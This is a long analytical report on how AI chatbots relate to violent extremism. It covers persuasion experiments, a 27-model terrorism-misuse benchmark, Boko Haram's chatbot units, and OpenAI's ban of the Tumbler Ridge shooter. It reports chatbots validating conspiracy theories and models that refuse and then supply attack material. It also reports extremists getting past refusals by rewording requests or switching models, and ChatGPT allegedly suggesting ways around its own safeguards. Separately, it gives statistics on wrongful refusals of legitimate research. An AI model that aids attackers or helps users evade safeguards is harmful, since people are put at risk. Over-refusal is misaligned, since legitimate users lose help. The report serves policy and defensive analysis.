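All these results concern what people said they believed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes to a model that either tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, or discussed something non-political. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

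| Effect of the persuasive conversation | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Kept a donation with the petition's sponsor, or chose the sponsor for one | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |

The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies worked best, adding 23.7 points.

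Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a method's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. This is limited evidence that the two effects are independent, because the first experiment compared only 15 combinations of model and method, and the second only eight strategies. With 15 points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5. The poor performance of factual arguments is more informative than the lack of correlation.

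Their most relevant finding for extremism is that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If extremist recruitment works in a similar way, a chatbot would be better at getting existing sympathisers to act than at converting strangers. Platform bans, by contrast, do most to protect people who barely know a movement exists.

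A smaller study, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), suggests a different result for people with strong views. Its 336 participants talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. Moderates seemed easier to persuade, and some participants with more extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. The finding about extreme views is exploratory and comes from reading the conversations. It also concerns chatbots that disagree with the user, so it does not apply to one that tells an extremist what he wants to hear.

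### From a petition to a militant group

Signing a petition is a much smaller step than joining a militant group. It is legal, respectable and takes a minute, while recruits to a militant group can lose their friends, jobs or freedom. The researchers also paid participants to talk to the AI, whereas a recruiter has to find people willing to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be the main obstacle to using AI persuasion in practice.

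Asking directly about violence makes a survey more relevant, but it still measures opinion. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), an experiment conducted after the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk, included four scales of support for political violence. McCauley and Moskalenko estimated that almost nobody with radical opinions acts on them, so even a clear change on such a scale would reveal little about recruitment.

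The experiments also cannot rule out a rare but serious effect. If a propaganda chatbot led one in every 100,000 users to join a violent group, a million users would yield ten recruits. In an experiment with 14,779 participants, the expected number of recruits would be 0.15, so researchers would most likely find none and report no effect. These studies are good evidence that conversation can change opinions and prompt easy actions, but they can't be used to set a useful upper limit on how many terrorists a chatbot might create.

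### Grievances in private conversation

People also talk to chatbots with no propagandist involved. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police caught at Windsor Castle with a crossbow, had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he had created in the Replika app, according to GNET (2024). Other users deliberately build extremist characters. Hall, the British terrorism-law reviewer, talked to several on Character.ai, including one that claimed to be a senior leader of the Islamic State and tried to recruit him.

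*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study for ISD, tested how ten ordinary chatbots respond to such users. The researchers wrote conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, ranging from first curiosity to the edge of harmful action, and rated about 1,800 replies. They worry that such conversations are private and can continue for a long time with nobody else present to disagree. On a social network, even a hostile reply shows a user that other people think differently.

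One in 30 replies from mainstream chatbots carried a high risk of contributing to radicalisation. Companion apps, which companies market as friends or partners, did worse than general-purpose chatbots because they more often validated what the user said. Gab's chatbot, Arya, gave high-risk replies in 162 of 180 cases. The most common problem in the riskier replies was agreement with a conspiracy theory; direct encouragement of violence was less common. Only Claude consistently calmed conversations down while recognising where they might be heading.

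The average risk score for mainstream chatbots also rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, on a scale from one to five. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on. The increase is small but a good reason to test long conversations as well as single questions.

These scores measure the replies, not their effect on real users, because researchers wrote the users' messages. A lonely teenager might be more susceptible than the persuasion experiments suggest, or might quickly lose interest. The Arya result shows how easily people can find a chatbot that agrees with them, but those who choose Gab's chatbot probably already share some of its views.

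People also disagree about when a chatbot should intervene. The Christchurch Call Foundation tested 11 chatbots on conversations about grievances and extremist ideas. Its adviser Mackenzie Rice told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that a chatbot failed a conversation if most of the judges marked it as a failure. The foundation used a majority rule because people disagree about what counts as harm in conversations so far removed from any attack.

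An agreeable chatbot can do only part of a movement's recruiting. It can answer patiently and flatter users at almost no cost, and some users will come to trust it. But unless the movement runs the chatbot, nobody behind it can invite a user to a meeting or vouch for him to other members, so he still has to find the group himself.

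## Refusals across AI models and Boko Haram's use of several chatbots

When an AI model refuses to help an extremist, he can ask another, so the effect of the refusal depends on how other models respond. Two studies published in July 2026 bear on this. One compared how 27 models handled terrorist requests, and the other drew on interviews with former members of an insurgent group that used six chatbots.

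### A terrorism benchmark for 27 models

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works with technology companies, built what it calls the first benchmark, or standard set of test questions, specifically for terrorist misuse of AI. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) gives the results for almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist activity. The models refused 57 per cent of them outright. In another 15 per cent of cases, the answer opened with a refusal but then supplied the material, so counting only the opening words would put the refusal rate at 72 per cent. About a third of all answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search.

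Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest among unaltered models. Results varied just as much by subject. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives and other edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. The lower rate is partly reasonable for knives, since most people who ask about them want to use them for cooking, but it is much harder to excuse for chemical weapons.

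Whether a chatbot should answer a question about knives often depends on what the user said earlier. Gizmodo, a technology news site, describes a separate test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which Claude would not say where to buy knives in Dublin after the user had asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school. Claude did best by the testers' standards, but it refused to give practical help in only 49 of 72 cases. Tech Against Terrorism sent each request on its own, with no follow-up, so its benchmark could not measure this kind of judgement.

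The benchmark was also narrow, using only English text and covering 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had listed. The organisation calls its figures a conservative floor because real users can keep trying after a refusal. It is right about persistence, but companies can also watch for suspicious conversations and close accounts, which a test of single answers does not measure.

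The ranking is approximate. If each model received an equal share of the requests, it responded to about 90, and the margin of error for a model that refused half of them would be about ten percentage points either way. With that margin, the ranking can distinguish the best models from the worst, but not models ranked next to each other. Each model gave only three or four responses for any one kind of misuse.

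Tech Against Terrorism wrote the requests, decided what counted as usable help and graded the answers. It also hopes developers will use its list of misuses in their own testing. None of this makes the results wrong, but outside graders should check them.

The published results mostly cover attacks, with little on propaganda. *XGUARD* (2025), a graded test of six models on extremist content, comes closer to covering propaganda but is too old to describe current models. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that Digital Public Square is building with the Christchurch Call Foundation to test whole conversations. Until someone publishes comparable figures for propaganda, the best guess is that models refuse requests for it less often than requests about explosives, because a request to translate a speech or design a poster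 may contain nothing violent.

### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria with two rival factions, JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of both factions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. The former members said they had used five American chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) and one Chinese chatbot, DeepSeek.

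Both factions set up special units to use the chatbots. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that each unit had five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they passed questions to a commander or the unit, which asked the chatbots and sent back advice. From about 2023, Islamic State operatives trained ISWAP members in person and online and gave them encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters.

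The units asked about bomb design, tactics, captured weapons and what had gone wrong in earlier attacks. One former fighter recalled sending 200 men into an attack and losing 60. With AI's help, he said, the group learned that 20 were sometimes enough. Other questions would seem harmless whichever model received them. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report, quotes a former ISWAP member who said the group had used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over the army's trenches.

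The chatbots sometimes refused to answer questions about explosives, weapons and attack planning. Former members described these refusals as manageable. Trained users got past some of them, and the unit could turn to another model if one refused.

### How far to trust the former members

There are good reasons to take these accounts seriously. In *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), from MCAC, a Maryland security centre, Juelich says that she has worked on the case for almost a decade and that such interviews take a lot of trust-building. Her interviewees included former commanders, according to ASIS International, and commanders dealt with the units directly. Members of two factions that fight each other also described much the same arrangements.

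But the men were speaking from memory. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, while nearly everything they described happened in 2023 and 2024. Former fighters may also exaggerate to impress a researcher, or credit a chatbot with their own ideas. The AI companies could check part of the story against their records if they could identify the men's user accounts.

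The evidence that AI made Boko Haram more capable is weaker than the evidence that the group used it. One former member said that the group's bombs became more powerful after it consulted AI. But foreign jihadists were visiting the camps during the same period, and some of them may have known about bombs. Interviews cannot show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot and how much from the visitors. HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

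The study is nonetheless hard to reconcile with the view that terrorists are adopting AI slowly. Wells, for example, relied partly on a count of AI-made posts on X, but Boko Haram's units left few public traces. Researchers who look mainly at propaganda would have missed them and may be missing similar units elsewhere.

Evidence from one organisation can't show what is typical, though. According to ASIS International's account of the study, Boko Haram is unusually quick to adapt. It also had the Islamic State's help. Juelich infers that the Islamic State has probably given similar training to its other affiliates. This is plausible, but her interviews cover only Nigeria.

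Extremists can also adopt AI quickly without it having a large effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the likely effect as "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools, in which someone used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence. These cases show that attackers use AI, but not that they would have failed without it. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks that involve AI, but not necessarily more attacks overall.

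### Why the most lenient model matters most

Models differed widely on the benchmark, and Boko Haram had several to choose from. This suggests that a determined group can get roughly as much help as the most lenient model available to it will give, however strict the average model is.

Suppose a group has access to six chatbots. Five of them refuse 95 per cent of its requests, the sixth refuses 30 per cent, and the group asks each in turn until one helps. If the refusals are independent of one another, the chance that at least one chatbot helps is:

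1 − (0.95⁵ × 0.30) ≈ 77 per cent

Refusals are probably not independent, because models tend to refuse the same alarming requests. If the strict chatbots answer only requests that the lenient one would also answer, the group succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The actual success rate should fall between that figure and the rate under full independence.

| | Group gets help, independent refusals | Group gets help, overlapping refusals |
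|---|---|---|
| Five chatbots refuse 95%, one refuses 30% | 77% | 70% |
| The five strict chatbots rise to 99% | 71% | 70% |
| The lenient chatbot rises to 95% | 26% | 5% |

Making the strict chatbots stricter barely reduces the group's success here. Bringing the lenient one up to their standard cuts that success by about two-thirds if refusals are independent, and by more than nine-tenths if they overlap. This supports convergence among AI companies more strongly than among platforms, because a group that changes chatbots keeps all its followers and loses only any difference in quality between the two models, while a banned group that moves to a smaller platform loses most of its followers.

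The calculation also shows why a company might see little reason to refuse. A strict company can truthfully say that its refusals make little difference while a lenient competitor exists, and the lenient company can say that the user would have found the answer elsewhere. Tech Against Terrorism compared the usable help from chatbots with that from a web search. For a group that already uses five other chatbots, this comparison overstates what a sixth adds, though not what all six add together. Any single model can therefore add little even when AI as a whole adds a lot.

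Refusals still hinder people with fewer resources. Boko Haram had staff, money and foreign trainers. Someone planning an attack alone has none of these and may give up or make a mistake that gets him caught. Dass says that some lone attackers now turn to chatbots for support they once got from Islamic State planners abroad, which makes this group worth obstructing. But people who act alone are not always isolated. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, two other analysts quoted by DW, found supporters of extremist groups discussing AI in messaging channels and sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

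### Open-weight models as substitutes

Even if every AI company adopted the same rules, extremists could still use open-weight models. Someone who runs one on their own computer needs no account and leaves no log with a company, and the developer cannot recall that copy if it turns out to give dangerous answers.

People can also remove an open-weight model's safety training. Two of the 27 models in the benchmark had been altered this way, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. They raise the overall share of usable answers, which DW puts at 32 per cent. If every request they complied with produced a usable answer, the share for the other 25 models would be about 27 per cent.

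Falcon3 is an open-weight model and ranks near the top, which shows that a developer can publish an open-weight model that refuses well. But the ranking covers only the version the developer released, which other people may then modify. With a closed model such as Claude, the company controls the version that everyone uses.

How much this matters depends on the task. An open-weight model that translates speeches well today will translate them just as well in ten years, and nobody can withdraw it. If such a model already does a job well enough, stricter refusals by the leading companies can't stop a propagandist from getting that help, although they can make him go to more trouble. For harder technical problems, the best closed models may offer help that no open-weight model can match. Refusals can keep that extra help from extremists, but only until a comparable open-weight model appears.

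Running a model privately is difficult because the largest models need expensive hardware and smaller ones make more mistakes. The chatbots that former Boko Haram members named were all commercial services, even though open-weight models existed at the time. Private models might have been too much trouble, or the group might equally have had no need of them because it found the refusals manageable. In the second case, stricter refusals would give it a reason to switch, so its past use of commercial services is a poor guide to what it would do next.

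Tech Against Terrorism proposes intervening where people distribute and test open-weight models, and does not want governments to ban them. A ban could hardly avoid also taking the models from companies and researchers who use them for privacy or cost. Websites that host model files could instead take down altered versions, for example, much as Google and Apple removed Parler from their app stores. That would make the files harder for casual users to find but would not affect copies already on people's computers.

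### Requests that models wrongly refuse

If models refused everything that resembled extremism, they would obstruct much of the work against it. A historian and a propagandist may ask a model to translate the same jihadist magazine. A journalist may ask what a killer's manifesto means, a moderator why a slogan is hateful, and a prevention worker which arguments a recruiter would use on a lonely teenager. The Center for Countering Digital Hate needed an AI model to read threatening replies when it searched X for thousands of them.

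The benchmark cannot measure how often models refuse legitimate users. All its requests came from terrorist uses, so a model that refused every question would have had a perfect score. The answers also depended heavily on the user's stated purpose, which a model cannot check. When users openly declared a harmful purpose, the models complied 17 per cent of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how models would respond to real terrorists, who seldom have a reason to announce their plans. A rule that treated every other stated purpose as a lie would shut out historians and journalists.

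In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) measured how often nine models wrongly refused to rewrite hateful posts in neutral language while keeping the meaning, a task related to moderation. The models refused between 3 and 32 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the collection of posts. Posts about nationality were 1.6 times as common among the refusals as in the collections as a whole, posts about religion 1.5 times and posts about political ideology 1.4 times. People who study extremism constantly work with all three subjects.

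These rates are probably higher than those of the best current systems. The nine models were mostly small or old, including GPT-3.5. Im and colleagues also counted an answer as a refusal if it did the task but added a moral lecture, which doesn't stop anyone from using the answer. Another AI model judged the answers, though people checked a sample.

Anthropic reports far lower rates for newer models. Its *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1, gives results for clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The company ran each test with and without the safety instructions it adds in its own chat app.

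| | Harmful answers, without and with the instructions | Wrongful refusals, without and with the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3%, then 0.5% | 0%, then 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7%, then 1.5% | 0.09%, then 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1%, then 0.5% | 0.01%, then 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3%, then 0.8% | 0.59%, then 1.54% |

For every model, the instructions reduced harmful answers but increased wrongful refusals, as one would expect. But the models differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. With the instructions, Fable 5.1 gave fewer harmful answers than Sonnet 5 and wrongly refused less than a quarter as often. A company can therefore reduce both errors by improving a model's judgement.

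These figures are limited because Anthropic tested its own models on cases it considered clear. A prevention worker's request for a convincing recruitment message is ambiguous, and neither test included people like her. The figures also leave out the extra filters on Anthropic's live services, which could cause more refusals. Refusals are also difficult to measure, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that the freely available tools for detecting them perform much worse than commercial ones.

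Even a low rate of wrongful refusal can affect many requests, because extremists are rare. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests about extremism and 100 come from extremists. At Fable 5.1's rates in the app, it would refuse nearly all of the 100, but also about 340 of the other 99,900, so more than three-quarters of its refusals would be wrongful. At a wrongful refusal rate of 10 per cent, which is within the range that Im and colleagues found, it would wrongly refuse almost 10,000.

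How a model refuses also affects how much the refusal hinders legitimate users. *Longitudinal Monitoring* cites earlier research in which users preferred refusals that gave a reason and offered an alternative. For instance, a model might decline to write a finished recruitment leaflet but still explain to a youth worker how such leaflets appeal to readers. That would often be enough for the youth worker, while giving a propagandist less than he wanted.

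Companies could also let people prove who they are. Anthropic already relaxes its biology safeguards for life-science organisations it has vetted, and a similar scheme could cover people who study extremism. It would suit universities and large platforms, which can easily show what they do. A freelance journalist, or a volunteer who moderates a recovery forum such as r/exredpill, may have no institution to vouch for them and may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

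## Banned accounts at AI companies and warnings to the police

Besides refusing a dangerous user's request, an AI company can close the account, keep reading what the user writes, or call the police. In June 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned a user over violent conversations but did not tell the police. Eight months later she carried out one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history.

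### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school, injured about two dozen other people and shot herself.

OpenAI uses automated tools and human investigators to look for violent misuse, according to a company statement in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. Its software flagged Van Rootselaar's account for what a lawsuit called "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Staff debated whether to tell the police, the magazine Mother Jones (2026) reported. Company leaders banned the account but did not tell the police, because they decided that the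 conversations did not show a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, which was OpenAI's threshold for a report. The plaintiffs allege that executives were protecting the company's image.

OpenAI has systems to stop banned users from opening new accounts, but Van Rootselaar got past them. The company found her second account only after the RCMP, Canada's national police force, named her as the killer, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, writes that she used "various accounts" after the ban, so there may have been more than two.

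What ChatGPT told her is much less certain. The fullest account is a second Mother Jones article, from September 2026, which does not disclose its sources. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) summarises it. According to the article, OpenAI banned her first account because she had asked for advice on mass killings at a famous shopping mall. ChatGPT then allegedly gave her tactical advice through her second account and suggested how to avoid its safeguards. OpenAI did not answer The Canadian Press' questions. In November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) described another media report, which alleged that ChatGPT also advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories. If these reports are accurate, the ban interrupted ChatGPT's help but did not end it.

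As far as the public record shows, Van Rootselaar did not belong to any extremist movement. In an October statement, the RCMP (2026) gave no motive and named no group. Documents that Canadian media fought to have released describe her as "obsessed" with guns, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns*. Crozier (2026), in *DOJ attacks mass murder fandom culture behind school shooting*, links the case to a culture of people who admire mass killers. This culture is closest to the "nihilistic" networks that Macdonald and Czerwinsky describe. The case is therefore good evidence about how an AI company handles a dangerous individual, but we can learn little from it about organised movements.

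American prosecutors have charged a man from Bellingham, Washington, with conspiring to commit murder in connection with the shooting. According to The Canadian Press' *FBI reveals what was in the killer's mind in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026), the FBI alleges that he and the shooter met online about three years ago and talked every day on Discord, a chat platform, in the six months before the attack. The RCMP contacted American authorities after receiving information from a platform she had used, which the RCMP did not name. Information from a technology company can evidently help the police, although in this case it came after the killings.

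### What changed afterwards

The day after the shooting, OpenAI had a previously arranged meeting with British Columbia officials. According to the Canadian site SeekYourSounds, the province complains that the company said nothing at the meeting about its concerns over the shooter and did not ask for an RCMP contact until the next day. OpenAI describes its approach to the police as proactive.

On 26 February OpenAI announced "immediate steps". It promised better detection and new rules for referring users to the police, with priority for the highest-risk offenders, according to Ground News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, said the company would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*.

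O'Leary concedes that the old threshold was too high for this case but says less about the new one. Any company would report this account after learning what its owner did. The harder question is how many similar accounts, belonging to people who never hurt anyone, the company would also report to the police under the new rule.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. The provincial government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI. In September British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make it easier to hold companies and individuals responsible for what an AI system does. That change would punish a company for what its chatbot wrote, but would not require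 it to warn the police about a user.

### Twelve plots that involved chatbots

*"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, analyses a larger set of cases, twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. Elsewhere it counts "at least eleven" terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The researchers left out propaganda and looked for operational use, meaning that AI played some part in preparing an attack.

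Operational use can cover anything from a question about explosives to help with a timetable, and the difference matters. In late August, for example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager they suspected of planning a school attack for ideological reasons. They alleged that he had used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", but the details are still secret, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether a chatbot taught him something difficult or something he could easily have found with a search engine.

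Plots that come to light are also a biased sample. For a plot to become known, someone has to carry out an attack or get caught, investigators have to find the conversations, and a police officer, prosecutor or journalist has to mention them in public. This is much more likely to happen to a plotter who uses a commercial chatbot under his own name than to one who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. The twelve plots therefore probably overrepresent careless people, as do cases of attackers who announce their plans on Instagram.

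The number of known plots can also grow without any change in what plotters do. Police now have more reason to search a suspect's chatbot history, and reporters have more reason to ask about it. Some of the increase since 2025 may come from this extra attention, though there is probably a real increase too, because more people use chatbots.

The worst gap in lists of plots, for judging restrictions, is that they leave out people whom a restriction stopped. If a chatbot refuses to help someone and he gives up, or a company bans him and he loses interest, there is no plot to record. Van Rootselaar's ban is public knowledge only because of what she did eight months later. A list of plots can therefore include every known failure of a refusal or a ban and none of the successes, so researchers can't use it to work out how often refusals and bans fail.

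The twelve cases show that people planning violence in Europe and North America use chatbots, which some researchers doubted not long ago. Discussing Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members, ICCT concludes that terrorist groups can easily get past all of the chatbots' guardrails. The men said only that the refusals were manageable.

### Refusing, banning, watching and reporting

A refusal withholds one answer but leaves the user's account open, so the company can still see what he asks. He can reword the request, but each new attempt gives the company more evidence about what he wants. Refusing is the least intrusive response and suits most cases, since most people who ask a worrying question have no plan to act.

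A ban withholds all help from a user, but the company also stops seeing what the user does unless it can recognise them when they return. Police and researchers have made a similar complaint about platform bans, which can hide extremists from investigators. OpenAI's ban seems to have had this effect. In June 2025, the company's software had flagged the user's account and its staff had discussed it. After the ban, she was using another account that nobody at OpenAI had connected with her.

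A returning user is also harder to spot on a chatbot than on a social network. The Islamic State supporters whom Twitter suspended had to advertise their new accounts to win back their followers, which helped Twitter find them. A chatbot user has no followers to win back, so she can open a new account with a different email address and use it privately. The company then has to recognise her from her payment details, her device or what she writes.

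The company could instead leave the account open, refuse dangerous requests and have staff read the user's later conversations. Staff could then keep monitoring the user and might see whether a fantasy was turning into a plan. But the company would be knowingly serving someone it considered dangerous, and it would have to be sure that the model kept refusing. If Mother Jones's account is right, ChatGPT did not keep refusing Van Rootselaar. Monitoring also requires trained staff, who would have to read the private conversations of many users who meant no harm.

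Only a report to the police involves people who can act on the danger offline. They can visit the user, talk to the family, look for weapons or compare the warning with what they already know. According to the FBI complaint, Van Rootselaar had spent time in an institution after setting fire to her room. OpenAI's reviewers probably could not have known this, and conversations that looked like dark fiction to them might have looked far more serious to someone who knew her history.

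This is a good argument against making imminence the test. A user who describes an attack months ahead is not an imminent danger, but a warning at that point leaves the most time to act. A company would also struggle to judge timing from text alone. Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police might have found no crime in the conversations and taken no further action.

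A company that bans someone for planning violence should at least consider reporting him to the police as well, because after the ban it can no longer see whether things get worse. Dukić and colleagues recommend that companies develop interventions beyond refusing requests and closing accounts. For many users in distress, a referral to a counsellor or prevention service would be more suitable than a report to the police.

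### Privacy and false alarms

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may type them out because no one is listening, and he may stop if he believes the company will call the police. He would then lose any benefit from the conversation, and nobody would be safer. Novelists, gamers and teenagers who like the macabre also write about killing.

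OpenAI used part of this argument to defend its high threshold for reporting users to the police. It wanted to avoid excessive reporting, partly because a police visit to a user's home can be distressing. The company had an interest in defending its decision, but the concern is real, and a visit from armed officers who expect a mass killer can also be dangerous.

The number of innocent people affected depends on how rare real attackers are. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. The company's software flags 90 per cent of the planners and one in 1,000 of the other users. Staff read every flagged conversation and decide whom to report. Under a narrow rule, which requires an imminent threat, they report 20 per cent of the flagged planners and 0.02 per cent of the other flagged users. Under a broad rule, they report 80 per cent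 of the flagged planners and 1 per cent of the other flagged users.

| | Planners | Other users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the software | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Reported under the narrow rule | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Reported under the broad rule | 72 | 1,000 | 7% |

The software is very accurate by most standards, yet more than 99.9 per cent of the people it flags are harmless. Sending every flag to the police would mean about 270 reports a day, nearly all of them false alarms. Having people review the flags first makes reporting practical, but it means strangers read the private conversations of 100,000 people who have done nothing wrong.

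Under the narrow rule, almost half of the reports identify real planners, but the company fails to report 82 of the 100 planners. The broad rule reports 54 more planners, but it also sends the police the names of 980 more innocent people, or about 18 for each additional planner. That many false alarms seem easy to justify if an officer starts by checking existing records and closes most cases without visiting anyone, but not if every report leads to a raid.

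The broad rule would also lose some of its value over time. Once people planning violence know that a company reports its users, the careful ones will use a model that runs on their own computer, and a growing share of the reports will be about careless planners and harmless people. Reporting would still be worth continuing, because careless people do commit attacks.

Privacy law may also restrict what companies can do with conversations. The main Canadian investigation, however, is about how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies to Van Rootselaar, including whether such replies could influence behaviour. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February, opened the investigation in June after the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce the material. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press'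 *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

The police have apparently had less trouble getting data. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) says that, according to an RCMP spokesman in September, every company the force had asked for data had complied. A criminal investigation can uncover the facts of one case, but it is not designed to find out how a company treats the thousands of flagged users who never commit a crime.

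### The figures that companies would need to publish

Real values for the table above would have to come from AI companies. OpenAI has published case studies of misuse that it stopped, and Anthropic has published totals of banned accounts. Case studies show what a company can catch, but the company chooses which ones to publish. A total of banned accounts includes spammers, fraudsters and everyone else who broke a rule, as well as extremists. Twitter's old count of accounts suspended for promoting terrorism was more useful than either, though it could not show how many supporters remained.

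| Figure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Accounts banned for violent extremism | How much extremist use the company finds |
| Banned users who later return, and how long they stay | Whether a ban ends the help or only interrupts it |
| Flagged accounts that staff read, and the share they clear | How many harmless people lose some privacy |
| Users reported to the police, and what the police found | How often a warning is right |
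| Time from the first violent request to the ban | How much help the user got beforehand |

The figure for returning users would be the hardest to produce, because a company can count only the returns it notices. OpenAI would have counted Van Rootselaar's ban as successful until February 2026. A company could improve its estimate by hiring testers to open new accounts after a ban and recording how many it caught, though testers would not behave exactly like real users.

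Companies would also have to explain their categories. One firm might class a user who admires a school shooter as a violent extremist, while another might file the same user under general violence, so their totals would differ even if they banned the same people. Czerwinsky and Macdonald recommend that developers describe how they test models for terrorist risks, both in transparency reports and in the technical documents that accompany new models. That would help outsiders judge a model's safeguards, but not how the company deals with users who get past them.

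Publishing also carries a risk, because details of what triggers a ban would help people avoid one. The figures in the table pose little of this risk because they describe results, not methods.

### Sharing warnings between companies

Van Rootselaar had at least two ChatGPT accounts and, according to the FBI, two Discord accounts. Each company could see only the activity on its own service. The FBI describes daily Discord conversations that began around August 2025, about two months after OpenAI's ban. A warning from OpenAI could therefore, in principle, have led Discord to look at those conversations as they happened.

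Two industry bodies could carry such warnings. Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism already share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. In early 2026, the forum set up a Signals Community of Practice, in which member companies, and platforms that the forum is advising on membership, develop a shared understanding of threats within legal and ethical limits. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI developers that shares information and agrees on good safety practice. It does not specialise in terrorism, but Czerwinsky and Macdonald think a channel between its members could help.

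Czerwinsky and Macdonald also want permanent channels between AI companies and social media platforms that outside researchers and people who work in violence prevention can contribute to. Researchers often watch the small sites whose owners are unlikely to join any industry scheme. As a model, Czerwinsky and Macdonald point to a database of AI disinformation incidents at the Alan Turing Institute in London, which collects cases so that others can learn from them.

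They mostly propose sharing patterns of behaviour, such as a new code word, a style of image or a service that extremists have begun to use, which raises few privacy problems. This would help with the AI-generated lions that Islamic State supporters post, since a platform could tell an AI company which combinations of requests to watch for. It would not have stopped Van Rootselaar from returning to ChatGPT or identified her to Discord.

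To do that, companies would have to share warnings about individuals, which is much riskier than sharing fingerprints of files. A fingerprint of an execution video identifies the same file everywhere, and anyone can check whether the match is right, whereas a warning about a person depends on somebody's judgement of what that person meant. If one company is wrong and the others copy its decision, a novelist could lose access to every major chatbot and social network at once, without knowing why or whom to ask. Warnings also wouldn't help identify anyone who used a different name and email address on each service.

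Companies could limit the damage by treating another company's warning as a reason to review an account, not to ban it. They could also warn each other only about users they had already judged serious enough to report to the police. In the invented example, that would be 38 people under the narrow rule and 1,072 under the broad one, instead of the 100,090 the software flagged.

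## Which findings carry over to AI help and which do not

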